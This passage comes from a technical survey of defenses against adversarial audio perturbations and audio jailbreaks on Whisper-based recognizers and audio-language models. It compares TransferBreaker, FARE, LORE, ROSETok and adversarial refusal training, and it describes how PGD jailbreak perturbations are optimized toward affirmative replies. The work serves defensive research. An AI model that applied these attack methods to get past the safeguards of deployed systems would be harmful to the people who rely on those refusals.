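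Two comparisons in the same data suggest that the second explanation accounts for part of the result. Momentum PGD and variance-tuned PGD do almost equal damage to the undefended model. But variance-tuned PGD, which is distinguished by transferring better to other models, causes nearly twice as many errors as momentum PGD against the version with cross-entropy training (30.29% versus 16.20%). A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies without changing the model's weights, also cut WER from 61.06% to 16.28% under plain PGD and to 7.52% under Muting Whisper. Adversarial training did better than the filter on every attack, but many of these perturbations were evidently fitted so closely to one model that almost any change disrupted them.

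All five attacks also add sound to the recording or put sound in front of it. Liao and colleagues' own attack instead alters speech features and resynthesizes the audio from them, and it got past all four trained versions.

### TransferBreaker: defending against a known starting point

Companies commonly fine-tune a public recognizer such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the new weights private, which makes transferred perturbations a realistic threat. An attacker can't compute gradients on the private model but can download the public one. Nafez and colleagues found that perturbations computed on the public model also work on the private one. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish speech instead of 30 lowered WER under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

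Their method, TransferBreaker, is a form of adversarial fine-tuning with three changes.

The main change is to compute training perturbations on the frozen base model, as the attacker would. Standard adversarial fine-tuning computes them on the model in training. In the small-perturbation approximation, the loss becomes

L(x) + ε( g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + g_ds_d ),

where g is the gradient of the model in training and each sᵢ is +1 or −1, the sign of the corresponding entry in the base model's gradient. Suppose a recording had only three samples, with a gradient of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 in the model in training and signs of +, − and − in the base model. Standard training would add a penalty of 1.0ε, the sum of the absolute values. Base perturbations add (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2)ε, or 0.6ε.

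The new penalty is also easier to remove. It is zero for a gradient of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, because 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. Standard training would still penalize that gradient by 0.6ε, and an attacker who knew the gradient could still raise the loss by that much. Base perturbations therefore train the model to resist one direction per recording, rather than every direction as in standard training.

The second change accounts for an attacker who knows the method and trains a similar model to craft attacks on. For a randomly chosen half of the training perturbations, each PGD step follows a weighted mixture of the gradients of the base model and the model being trained. The base model's weight falls from 95% at the first step to 50% at the tenth and last. This favors perturbations that work on both models, since those are most likely to transfer.

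The third change is a penalty on representation drift in the encoder:

(1/d) ‖ h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x) ‖²,

where h_t(x + δ) is the trained encoder's output for the perturbed recording, h_b(x) is the base encoder's output for the clean one, and d is now the number of values in the output. Nafez and colleagues added this latent penalty after noticing that recordings with more drift also had more transcription errors. The fixed reference rules out a useless solution in which the encoder gives every recording the same features. It also worked better than using the trained encoder's own clean features. For Whisper-medium in Polish, WER under attack was 28.4% with no latent penalty, 26.6% with the encoder's own features as the reference and 24.2% with the base model's.

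The full loss adds the clean transcription loss, four times the perturbed transcription loss and 2.5 times the latent penalty.

Nafez and colleagues tested four recognizers, including two versions of Whisper, in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, with about 30 hours of training speech per language. The table shows word error rate (WER), in percent, under perturbations computed on the base model with 50 steps at 27 decibels.

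| Recognizer and language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Polish | 86.7 | 44.0 | 24.2 |
| Whisper-medium, Portuguese | 83.6 | 42.9 | 21.7 |
| Whisper-medium, Arabic | 110.0 | 58.4 | 36.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, Polish | 68.4 | 32.2 | 20.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, Portuguese | 75.8 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, Arabic | 106.1 | 52.6 | 38.0 |
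| Average of all four recognizers | 92.6 | 42.8 | 27.8 |

For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning gave an average WER of 16.4% on clean speech. The results do not depend on one attack method. Seven other ways of computing perturbations on the base model gave Whisper-medium a WER of 22.5% to 26.0% in Polish, close to the 24.2% in the table.

Most of the improvement comes from the base perturbations. Used alone, they gave Whisper-medium a WER of 22.4% in Polish, slightly better than the full method, and adding the latent penalty lowered it to 19.5%. The mixed gradients, which are meant to resist the attacker who trains a similar model, made this result worse. Nafez and colleagues accepted somewhat more errors under the simpler attack in exchange for that resistance.

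Narrowing the threat helps because resisting every small perturbation is very hard for a recognizer. Whisper writes a long sequence of tokens, choosing each from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and one wrong choice can cause errors in the rest. Standard adversarial fine-tuning uses part of the training to flatten the loss in directions that an attacker with only the base model would never find, which leaves less for the directions such an attacker could find. Doubling the number of passes through the data did not close the gap, lowering WER in Polish only from 44.0% to 41.5%.

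The gain depends on the attacker being as limited as the training assumed. When Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations directly on the trained models, WER with TransferBreaker was between 54.5% and 61.0%, about the same as with standard adversarial fine-tuning. The method also depends on keeping the new weights private. Many audio-language models use a public Whisper encoder unchanged, so their developers would have to retrain it and keep the result private to get the same benefit.

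### From transcription to jailbreaks

No published study appears to have put an adversarially trained Whisper encoder into an audio-language model and tested it against jailbreaks. The survey by Feng and colleagues lists only one defense that uses adversarial training with PGD, and it applies to a model that combines a conformer encoder, not Whisper, with Google's FLAN-T5 language model. The closest work is ROSETok, a speech tokenizer by Zhang and colleagues. It was trained partly on attacked audio to match the features Whisper produces from clean audio, but Whisper served only as the teacher. Its tests measure the quality of reconstructed speech and the understanding of spoken commands.

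The transcription results may not carry over in full to audio-language models, partly because builders of these models discard Whisper's decoder, where some of the errors arise. Nafez and colleagues give the example of a Portuguese sentence about a train that arrived ten minutes late. Under attack, Whisper transcribed it as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. When the features became unreliable, the decoder produced fluent text of a kind common in its training data. If adversarial training updates the whole recognizer, some of the robustness may come from the decoder learning to avoid such failures, and an audio-language model would lack that part.

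A more serious problem is that the loss in adversarial training on transcripts penalizes a perturbation only if it makes the correct words less likely, which a jailbreak doesn't need to do. Whisper's transcripts of the jailbreak recordings by Chen and colleagues were still recognizably harmful. A recognizer could therefore pass every transcription test and still produce features that suppress the backbone's refusal.

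TransferBreaker's latent penalty partly closes this gap because it applies to the encoder's whole output, including features that don't affect the transcript. It also ties that output to the original encoder's clean features, which might let an existing backbone work with the retrained encoder without being retrained itself. But the perturbations used in training are still designed to cause transcription errors, and the encoder's output may shift just as far as before under a perturbation designed to produce a compliant answer.

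## Training the encoder to keep its embeddings stable

Developers can also train an encoder to resist perturbations using only plain audio, with no transcripts, harmful requests or refusals. They freeze one copy of the original encoder and train a second copy to produce the same features (often called embeddings) for perturbed audio as the frozen copy produces for clean audio. The loss is essentially TransferBreaker's latent penalty used on its own. Developers search for the perturbations that shift the features most, rather than those that cause transcription errors, so training also covers perturbations that leave every word intact, as a jailbreak can.

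### One loss for two goals

The objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² ],

where f₀ is the frozen encoder, f_θ is the copy in training, and x, δ and ε are the recording, the perturbation and its size limit, as before. The inner search is projected gradient descent (PGD) on the squared distance between the two sets of features. Attackers can run much the same search. *SoundBreak* (2026) describes an attack that pushes the embeddings of perturbed audio toward a right angle with the clean ones. When training starts, the two copies are identical, so both the distance and its gradient are zero at δ = 0. The search therefore has to begin from a small random perturbation.

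Minimizing this loss makes the features stable and keeps them close to the original ones. Because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, the maximum is at least the squared distance for clean audio. If the maximum for a recording is 0.04, the new encoder's features lie within 0.2 of the original clean features for every allowed version of that recording, including the clean one. The language backbone was trained on the original features, so its input stays close to what it was trained on, and the developer can swap in the new encoder without retraining the connector or the backbone.

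The bound applies whatever the attacker's goal, but PGD may miss the true maximum, so the actual distance could exceed it. The effect of a distance of 0.2 also depends on the backbone. Foo and Lee measured the refusal margin, which is how strongly a model prefers to open with "Sorry" over "Sure". If that margin can change by at most K per unit of distance, a model with a margin of M on clean audio keeps a positive margin under attack as long as 0.2K is less than M. A backbone with a large K could stop refusing after a small shift.

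### FARE: swapping in a robust image encoder

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of training for images in *Robust CLIP* and called it FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). They applied it to CLIP, an OpenAI image encoder that many vision-language models use, much as audio-language models use Whisper's encoder. Fine-tuning took two passes through a standard image collection, with ten PGD steps per image, and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

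An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tuned CLIP on labeled images and compared features by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so training could change the features' length arbitrarily. A language model that takes the features directly as input would then receive vectors unlike those it was trained on. FARE's squared distance penalizes changes in length as well as direction.

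Schlarmann and colleagues put the FARE and TeCoA encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, without retraining the rest of it. On clean images, its average score on four captioning and question-answering tests was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attack, with each pixel value changed by up to 4/255 of its range, the scores were 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0. Both encoders therefore made LLaVA more robust but noticeably lowered its scores on clean images. FARE did better against attacks that tried to make the model output one exact sentence. At the same limit, all 150 of these attacks succeeded with the original encoder, and none did with FARE.

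They also tested jailbreaks by optimizing an image against each version of LLaVA and pairing it with 40 harmful written prompts. The table shows how many prompts produced harmful output.

| Limit on the image perturbation | Original CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

FARE removed most of the harm added by perturbations of up to 32/255, eight times the limit used in training. LLaVA still answered the dozen or so prompts that it answers without any attack, as expected from a loss that only preserves the original clean features. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness because it used a single attack method.

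Speech may be harder to protect than the images in this test, where the harmful request arrived as text and the image carried only the perturbation. In a spoken jailbreak, one recording can carry both, so the encoder has to preserve the words while suppressing the perturbation's effect.

### How closely to match the original encoder

In practice the loss never reaches zero, and while it is large, the clean features can also move a long way. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE was unstable early in training and that accuracy on clean images fell substantially, especially at limits of 8/255 and 10/255. The obvious remedy, adding a second term with a fixed weight for the distance between the new and original features of the clean image, gave a poor trade-off in their tests, where each gain in robustness came with a considerable loss of clean accuracy.

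LORE, their successor to FARE, sets a ceiling instead:

‖ f_θ(x) − f₀(x) ‖² ≤ ρ ‖ f₀(x) ‖².

With ρ = 0.1, the features of a clean image may move by at most √0.1, or about 32%, of their original length. A small second network sets the penalty for movement for each image, raising it when the features move beyond this limit and lowering it when they stay within it. Increasing ρ improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. At a given level of clean accuracy, LORE was more robust than training with a fixed penalty weight. These comparisons used image classification and did not test jailbreaks.

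Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to the original features limits robustness. They used an encoder that was adversarially trained from the start on image-caption pairs from the web and never had to match CLIP's features. They then trained LLaVA's connector and language model to use its features. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, this version scored 41.6 on captioning and answered 25.9% of questions correctly, compared with 13.0 and 14.2% for FARE. It also scored higher than FARE on captioning clean images, at 96.1 compared with 87.6.

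The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching, because the new encoder also had far more adversarial training and a language model fitted to it. Another encoder in the same study also didn't have to match CLIP's features, but its adversarial training used only the smaller image collection that FARE used. It scored worse than FARE, with 7.3 for captioning and 10.1% for questions. Removing the matching requirement is evidently not enough by itself. Malik and colleagues call large-scale adversarial training on images with text the critical factor.

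The order of training also mattered. Training the connector and language model of a standard LLaVA on attacked images lowered its captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and it scored zero under the strongest attack. With the robust encoder, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. Also updating the encoder during this training lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

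This suggests that an audio developer that trains its own encoder, as Alibaba now does, could include adversarial training from the start and then train the backbone to work with that encoder. A developer that has built on Whisper's encoder and doesn't want to retrain the backbone would have to use something like FARE or LORE and accept the limits of matching the original encoder's embeddings.

### Correcting the features of a frozen audio encoder

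Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried feature matching on non-speech sounds in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*. They used UniBind, a model that maps images, video, audio and other kinds of input into one shared set of features. On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds such as barking dogs, UniBind classified 70.6% of clean recordings correctly. A perturbation limited to 2/255 cut this to 7.7%.

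Their defense left the encoder unchanged and added a small network, called a projection head, after it. They first trained the head to reproduce the encoder's clean features, then trained it on attacked recordings with one of three losses. Feature matching pulled the head's output for attacked audio toward its earlier output for clean audio. Classification pulled the output for attacked audio toward a fixed point for the correct category. The contrastive loss pulled recordings of the same category together and pushed different categories apart. The table shows percentage accuracy on ESC-50 for their standard-sized head.

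| Training loss | Clean sounds | Attacked sounds (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| No added head | 70.6 | 1.5 |
| Feature matching | 19.5 | 30.9 |
| Classification | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| Contrastive | 63.5 | 15.1 |

Feature matching did badly on clean sounds. Liao, Ren and colleagues had left clean recordings out of the second stage because they thought the first stage had already taught the head to preserve them. This was wrong for audio, and a limit like LORE's might have prevented the drop in clean accuracy. A version that changed the head much less, through a small low-rank update, kept clean accuracy at 67.5%, but its accuracy under attack was only 4.9%.

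The results under attack also look too good. With both feature matching and classification, the model did better on attacked sounds than on clean ones. An attacker optimizing against the defended model could always leave the sounds unchanged, so the model can't do better under such an attack than on clean sounds. The perturbations must have come from a search that did not fully account for the new head. The results therefore show that a head can learn to undo a known kind of distortion, but not whether it would withstand an adaptive attack.

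Freezing the encoder is another limitation. Its features still drift, and the head can correct them only if enough of the original information survives, as Liao, Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Their audio test also did not include a language model or jailbreaks.

Other methods let the features change and match the model's answers instead. *AnchorPrompt* (Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues, 2026) freezes an entire audio-language model and trains a block of extra vectors, placed between the audio and the question, so that the model's answers on perturbed audio agree with its answers on clean audio. *EchoDistill* (2026) describes training the model itself on noisy recordings, with guidance from a frozen copy that receives the clean versions. Matching answers is less strict than matching features, because a shift in the features isn't penalized if it makes no difference to the answer. But answer matching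 teaches the model to keep refusing only if the training questions include some that it should refuse. In principle, feature matching doesn't require such questions.

### StableToken: holding tokens steady under random noise

Training a speech tokenizer on transcripts does little to keep its output stable, because the loss doesn't change if a different token still leads to the right words. *StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a tokenizer that uses voting. The tokenizer is built from the largest Whisper model, with a rounding step inserted halfway through the encoder. This step produces 25 tokens a second, each 13 bits long.

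Five parallel branches each compute their own version of the 13 bits, and a majority vote decides each bit separately. This can recover a token that most branches get wrong. Suppose the correct token, shortened to three bits, is 110, and the branches return 110, 110, 010, 100 and 111. Three of the five tokens are wrong, but each bit has four correct votes out of five, so the result is still 110.

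During training, a random minority of the branches receives a noisy version of the recording while the rest receive the clean one. An added loss penalizes disagreement:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖ pᵢ − p̄ ‖²,

where n is the number of branches, pᵢ is the output of branch i before rounding, and p̄ is the average over all the branches. Most branches hear clean audio, so the average stays near the clean value and the noisy branches move toward it.

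Song and colleagues measured how much of the token sequence changed when they added noise to a recording. Across six kinds of noise, the average change was 10.2% for StableToken and 26.2% for S3Tokenizer, the best earlier tokenizer of the same type. The test didn't cover jailbreaks or transcription, and all of the noise was random or natural.

### ROSETok: matching Whisper under noise and attack

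ROSETok, the tokenizer by Zhang and colleagues, combines feature matching with optimized perturbations. It consists of an encoder, a rounding step that uses nine codebooks, and a decoder that rebuilds the audio. During training, ROSETok's encoder receives altered speech and a frozen Whisper encoder receives the clean original. The matching loss is

1 − cos( z, z_W ),

where z is the output of ROSETok's encoder and z_W is Whisper's. Other losses train the decoder to rebuild clean audio.

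Zhang and colleagues matched features rather than tokens because tokens can change without loss of meaning. Random noise with the same energy as their attack changed 56% of S3Tokenizer's tokens. Yet similar noise raised the average word error rate (WER) of nine speech recognizers only from 2.5% to 3.4% on one set of English recordings.

Zhang and colleagues trained ROSETok in two stages. They first trained it on 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with random noise added, which took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors. They then fine-tuned it at one-twentieth of the first stage's learning rate on 2,000 recordings from an English audiobook collection, perturbed with T-SemAttack, their attack on several encoders at once. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 updates of 64 recordings each, so it used each perturbed recording about 64 times.

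In the second stage, T-SemAttack computes perturbations on other encoders, including Whisper's and HuBERT's, without using ROSETok's gradients. Full adversarial training, by contrast, recomputes the perturbations as the model changes.

To test the result, Zhang and colleagues fed each tokenizer's features, taken before rounding, to a small language model, SmolLM2-135M. They trained the model on clean recordings to recognize the intent of short spoken commands, then tested it on clean, noisy and attacked recordings. The table shows the scores out of 100. XY-Tokenizer is one of the tokenizers that Zhang and colleagues do not class as robust.

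| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, first stage only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, both stages | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken has the best scores on clean and noisy speech but loses almost two-thirds of its score under attack, so stability under random noise again did not provide stability under optimized perturbations. Rounding did not help, since StableToken's score under attack fell further, to 27.9, when the language model received features taken after the vote.

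ROSETok's score of 62.4 after the first stage is more surprising because it had been trained only on random noise by then. Part of its lead over StableToken may come from the choice of attack. T-SemAttack optimizes its perturbations partly against Whisper's encoder, and StableToken is built from Whisper. ROSETok's encoder has a different architecture. ROSETok was also trained on noise up to three times the attack's amplitude limit. The comparison can't separate these effects from the benefit of matching Whisper's features.

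The gain from 62.4 to 77.9 is easier to interpret because it came from one short stage of fine-tuning on the same tokenizer. That stage lowered the score under random noise by 3.6 points. It raised the intelligibility of speech rebuilt from attacked recordings from 0.842 to 0.903, on an automatic scale with a maximum of 1, but lowered it for clean recordings from 0.966 to 0.945.

Zhang and colleagues measured what each part of the first stage contributes in smaller training runs, using a simple classifier in place of the language model and random noise in place of the attack. The full method scored 61.1 on clean commands and 60.0 on noisy ones. Without noise in training, the scores were 69.3 and 11.4, and without the matching loss they were 7.1 and 5.2. Nearly all of the encoder's ability to capture what words mean therefore came from matching. Training with noise preserved that ability on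 noisy speech but lowered the clean score by about eight points. The choice of teacher also mattered. In a separate comparison on clean commands, an encoder trained to match Whisper scored 73.9 and one trained to match HuBERT scored 31.5, although both reconstructed audio equally well.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the tests use the same attack that supplied the recordings for the second stage. A score of 77.9 shows that ROSETok learned to resist T-SemAttack on new recordings. An attacker with access to ROSETok could use its gradients to compute perturbations, but the published tests don't include that attack. Zhang and colleagues say that the tokenizer's robustness depends on its training data and on the assumed attacker, and that it is not a complete defense.

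ROSETok also hasn't shown that a developer could put a robust encoder into a finished audio-language model. SmolLM2-135M learned to use each tokenizer's features from scratch, so its encoder was never replaced after training. ROSETok's matching loss uses cosine similarity, which, as with TeCoA, doesn't constrain the length of the features. An existing backbone trained on Whisper's output might therefore need retraining before it could use the robust encoder's features.

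No jailbreak figures exist for ROSETok. The command test measures how well the meaning of the words reaches the language model, not whether the model would refuse. The closest evidence on refusal is still FARE's test on 40 prompts with images. An equivalent test for speech would involve training Whisper's encoder the same way, swapping it into a model such as Qwen2-Audio, and optimizing jailbreaks against the combined system.

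## Training the whole model to refuse perturbed speech

Matching features leaves refusal to the language backbone. A developer can also train for refusal directly, by perturbing spoken harmful requests until the model starts to comply and then training it to refuse those recordings. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) did this at Amazon in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, and measured jailbreaks rather than transcription errors. A year earlier, Peri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, had called adversarial training impractical for language models because it needs so much computation.

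### The training loop

The method needs two sets of spoken questions. Each harmful question comes with an affirmative reply, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", and a refusal. Each ordinary question comes with a helpful answer. Training then alternates between the two sets:

1. Take a batch of harmful questions. In the bookshop, one might be a request for the murderer's name.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent (PGD) to perturb each recording so that the affirmative reply becomes more likely, as a jailbreak attacker would.
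3. Update the weights to make the refusal more likely on the perturbed recording.
4. After one pass through the harmful questions, make one pass through the ordinary questions, without perturbations and with the helpful answers as targets. Then start again with new perturbations.

As a formula, the adversarial passes look for

min over θ of E[ L( f_θ(x + δ*), y_refuse ) ],

where δ* is the perturbation that PGD finds when it tries to minimize L( f_θ(x + δ), y_comply ). (The objective printed in the paper has the affirmative reply as the training target, which would teach the model to comply, but the pseudocode and the text both use the refusal.)

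In adversarial training for transcription, the attacker raises the same loss that the developer lowers. Here they use different losses, linked because the probabilities of all possible first words add up to 1. If the attack raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 70%, "Sorry" can have at most 30%, and a refusal that opens with "Sorry" has a loss of at least 1.2. But the perturbation that makes "Sure" most likely may not make "Sorry" least likely, so even a perfect search might miss the worst case for refusal.

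Alexos and colleagues also left out the projection, so the perturbation is limited only by the size and number of steps, with no fixed limit ε. In training, they took 50 steps of 0.001 for the larger of their two models and 30 for the smaller, so a sample could change by at most 0.05 or 0.03, respectively.

### Which weights changed

The encoder is a 24-layer conformer, a network that combines self-attention with convolution. Each layer has eight attention heads and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Two convolutional blocks then shorten the sequence and pass it to a backbone from Google's FLAN-T5 family, with either 800 million or 3 billion parameters. Google did not train these backbones to be safe. When Peri and colleagues gave the larger one written harmful questions, only 2.2% of its answers were safe. The combined models therefore had to learn refusal during fine-tuning, whereas most audio-language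 models inherit it from text training.

For both safety tuning and adversarial training, Alexos and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W + (10/16) · B · A.

B has only 16 columns and A has only 16 rows, so if W is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

They don't specify which matrices received a correction, or whether training also updated the encoder or the convolutional blocks. Earlier work from Amazon suggests that the encoder stayed fixed. In *SpeechVerse*, Das, Dingliwal and colleagues (2024) joined the same kind of encoder to the larger FLAN-T5 model, froze both, and trained only the convolutional blocks, the weights that combine the encoder's layers, and the LoRA corrections. Peri and colleagues did the same, which left about 27 million trainable parameters with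 the larger backbone.

If Alexos and colleagues followed this practice, training did not change how far a given perturbation shifts the encoder's output. The model would have learned to refuse despite the shift, and its results would provide little evidence about the value of a more robust encoder.

### Four hours of harmful speech

Both models first learned to transcribe 960 hours of audiobooks. They then trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, on 160,000 spoken questions and answers, about 150 hours of speech. The models at this stage are the "base models" in the results below. Adversarial training added 100 epochs, alternating between ordinary questions and 6,600 recordings of harmful ones, which average about two seconds each and total four hours. For comparison, Alexos and colleagues gave other copies of the base models ordinary safety tuning, with the same harmful questions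 and refusals but no perturbations.

All the questions are synthetic speech. Amazon's synthesizer produced the ordinary ones, and two public synthesizers, XTTS and Bark, produced the harmful ones from four public text collections, using 2 to 26 voices for each. The test set is 66 harmful recordings held out from training, but it's unclear whether the training set included any of the same questions in other voices. Alexos and colleagues tested on synthetic speech because they knew of no public recordings of people reading such questions, although Peri and colleagues had made 360 for their own tests.

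With this design, the model could learn to refuse based on two cues besides the meaning of the words. In training, the correct response is a refusal for every perturbed recording and help for nearly every clean one. The harmful questions also come from different synthesizers than the ordinary ones, so a model could partly learn to refuse XTTS and Bark voices. The perturbation can't be the only cue, because the adversarially trained models also refused most harmful questions in clean speech. But the test recordings came from the same synthesizers as the harmful training recordings, so the voices may explain some of those refusals. The published results don't include tests with ordinary questions in those voices, with and without perturbations, which would show how much the models rely on these cues.

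### Safety rates under attack

The safety rate is the share of answers that a language model, acting as judge, does not mark as unsafe, which equals 100% minus the attack success rate. This judge missed about a third of the answers that people had marked unsafe. On clean speech, the larger model's safety rate was 59.1% for the base version, 97.0% after ordinary safety tuning and 100% after adversarial training. The smaller model's rates for the same three versions were 48.4%, 85.3% and 90.7%.

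The table shows safety rates under a white-box attack with 50 steps of size 0.001, and the average number of steps successful attacks needed. The hours refer to the ordinary speech used in training.

| Training | Larger model: safety rate | Larger model: steps | Smaller model: safety rate | Smaller model: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 150 hours | 12.1% | 8 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Ordinary safety tuning, 150 hours | 48.5% | 17 | 7.6% | 13 |
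| Adversarial, 25 hours | 18.2% | 19 | 25.8% | 18 |
| Adversarial, 50 hours | 60.6% | 23 | 33.3% | 19 |
| Adversarial, 150 hours | 71.2% | 19 | 19.7% | 14 |

With 150 hours of ordinary speech, adversarial training cut the attack success rate on the larger model to 28.8%, from 51.5% after ordinary safety tuning. The smaller model improved too, but two-thirds of attacks still succeeded against its best version. Alexos and colleagues report that adversarial training with 150 hours of speech improved safety by 45% to 300% relative to ordinary safety tuning. The lower figure fits the larger model, whose safety rate rose from 48.5% to 71.2%. The upper figure fits the smaller model only with 50 hours. With 150 hours, its safety rate rose from 7.6% to 19.7%, a gain of about 160%.

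The experiment didn't include a model trained to refuse harmful questions with random noise added, so the results can't separate the benefit of optimizing the perturbations from the benefit of changing the sound in any way. Feng and colleagues list this defense in their survey, but they tested only defenses that leave the model's weights unchanged.

### Why more ordinary speech helped only the larger model

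The amount of ordinary speech mattered as much as the adversarial training. With 25 hours, the larger model did much worse than after ordinary safety tuning, scoring 18.2% compared with 48.5%. With 150 hours, it did much better. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, and Alexos and colleagues suggest that it overfitted with more.

Another possible explanation is that the smaller model forgot some of its refusal training. With 150 hours of ordinary speech, the model sees 24 ordinary questions for every harmful one, compared with fewer than eight with 50 hours. After each adversarial epoch, it therefore trains for a long stretch mostly on answering. Roh and colleagues observed such an effect in three larger audio-language models. Fine-tuning them on randomly chosen harmless questions raised the rate of harmful answers in 15 of 18 comparisons. On one set of harmful requests, the rate for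 Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, rose from 7.7% to 13.9% with a quarter of the questions, 18.3% with half and 24.6% with three quarters. A backbone with 800 million parameters may have less capacity to learn both to answer and to refuse at once.

The ordinary speech probably also contained some refusals, which could explain why the larger model benefited from more of it. This speech matches the training set of Peri and colleagues in size and sources, and that set combined general instructions with examples written to teach safe behavior. General instructions can also help. Adding them raised the share of safe answers to clean speech from 92.2% to 97.5% in Peri and colleagues' version of the larger FLAN-T5 model, but lowered it from 91.9% to 84.2% in a model whose backbone had already had safety tuning.

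None of this fully explains why the larger model did poorly with 25 hours. Alexos and colleagues report only one trained model for each setting, so some of the difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

### Step size, step count and the attacker's effort

Alexos and colleagues also varied the step size for the larger model and kept the number of steps at 50. The attack has no projection, so larger steps also allow a larger perturbation, which is listed in the second column.

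| Step size | Largest possible change to a sample | Base | Ordinary safety tuning | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 59.1% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 41.5% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 40.9% | 78.8% | 93.9% |
| 0.0002 | 0.01 | 28.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| 0.0005 | 0.025 | 16.7% | 60.6% | 77.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 12.1% | 48.5% | 71.2% |

Adversarial training gave the highest safety rate at every step size. Its lead over ordinary safety tuning was 3 percentage points without an attack and nearly 23 at a step size of 0.001. That was both the step size used in training and the largest tested, so the results don't show how safe the model is against perturbations beyond those it was trained on.

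With the step size fixed at 0.001, safety rates fell as the number of steps increased, and adversarial training again did best throughout. For most models the decline had leveled off by 100 steps. Alexos and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack had done about as much damage as it could, which may be too optimistic. Djanibekov and colleagues ran attacks for up to 1,000 steps and needed 600 to 800 to jailbreak Qwen2-Audio on 80% of requests, or 400 to 700 for LLaMA-Omni. They also found that larger steps failed more often, probably because they were too coarse to follow the gradient closely. An attack can therefore stall with steps of 0.001 when a longer one with smaller steps would still succeed, and the 71.2% could be lower under such an attack.

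Alexos and colleagues also count the steps in each successful attack, reasoning that a good defense makes the attacker work harder. For the larger model, successful attacks took an average of 19 steps after adversarial training with 150 hours of ordinary speech, only slightly more than the 17 after ordinary safety tuning.

The average number of steps counts only successful attacks. Suppose attacks on one model succeed after 10 steps on one recording and 30 on another, while attacks on a second model succeed after 10 steps on the first recording and never on the other. The second model is safer, but its average is 10 steps and the first model's is 20. The average can also stay the same when safety changes substantially. The larger model's average was 19 steps both when its safety rate was 18.2% and when it was 71.2%.

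### How loud the perturbations were

Alexos and colleagues describe their perturbations as barely perceptible, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) above 50 decibels. That figure is hard to reconcile with a step of 0.001. Audio software commonly stores samples as numbers between −1 and 1. If speech on that scale has a typical amplitude of 0.1, the first step moves nearly every sample by 0.001, which already lowers the SNR to 40 decibels.

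Further steps generally make the perturbation louder. If each sample moved up or down at random, the typical change after n steps would be √n times the change after the first. Successful attacks on the best model took 19 steps on average. After that many steps, the SNR would be about 27 decibels with random movement, or about 14 decibels if every sample kept moving in the same direction.

Measurements by Peri and colleagues suggest a similar range. They attacked closely related models with steps of 0.00001 and found average SNRs of 62 to 68 decibels. If the attacks took the same number of steps but each step were 100 times as large, the SNRs would fall by 40 decibels, to between 22 and 28.

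The paper doesn't specify the waveform's scale, and a different scale could make the stated figure correct. Some speech systems rescale each recording to a typical amplitude of 1. The SNR would then be 60 decibels after the first step and 50 after ten random steps, but successful attacks on the safety-tuned and adversarially trained models took at least 13 steps on average. If samples were stored as 16-bit whole numbers, which run up to 32,767, the SNR would be about 130 decibels after the first step, but rounding back to whole numbers would erase the perturbation. The figure might also come from the smaller steps in the sweep, since a step of 0.00005 starts at 66 decibels on the common scale.

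The larger model reached a safety rate of 71.2%, so it still gave harmful answers to 28.8% of requests. On the common scale, the perturbations it faced were probably audible as a faint hiss, about as loud as those in the main TransferBreaker tests. If the SNR really was above 50 decibels, the model failed that often against perturbations with less than one hundred-thousandth of the power of the speech.

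## Perturbing hidden representations, and the choice of where to train

Alexos and colleagues needed up to 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) for each training perturbation, and each step required backpropagation through the whole model to the waveform. A developer can avoid this search by perturbing the model's hidden representations instead of the audio. *Rebellion* (Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind for Qwen2-Audio and tests it on jailbreaks rather than transcription.

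### Rebellion's training loop

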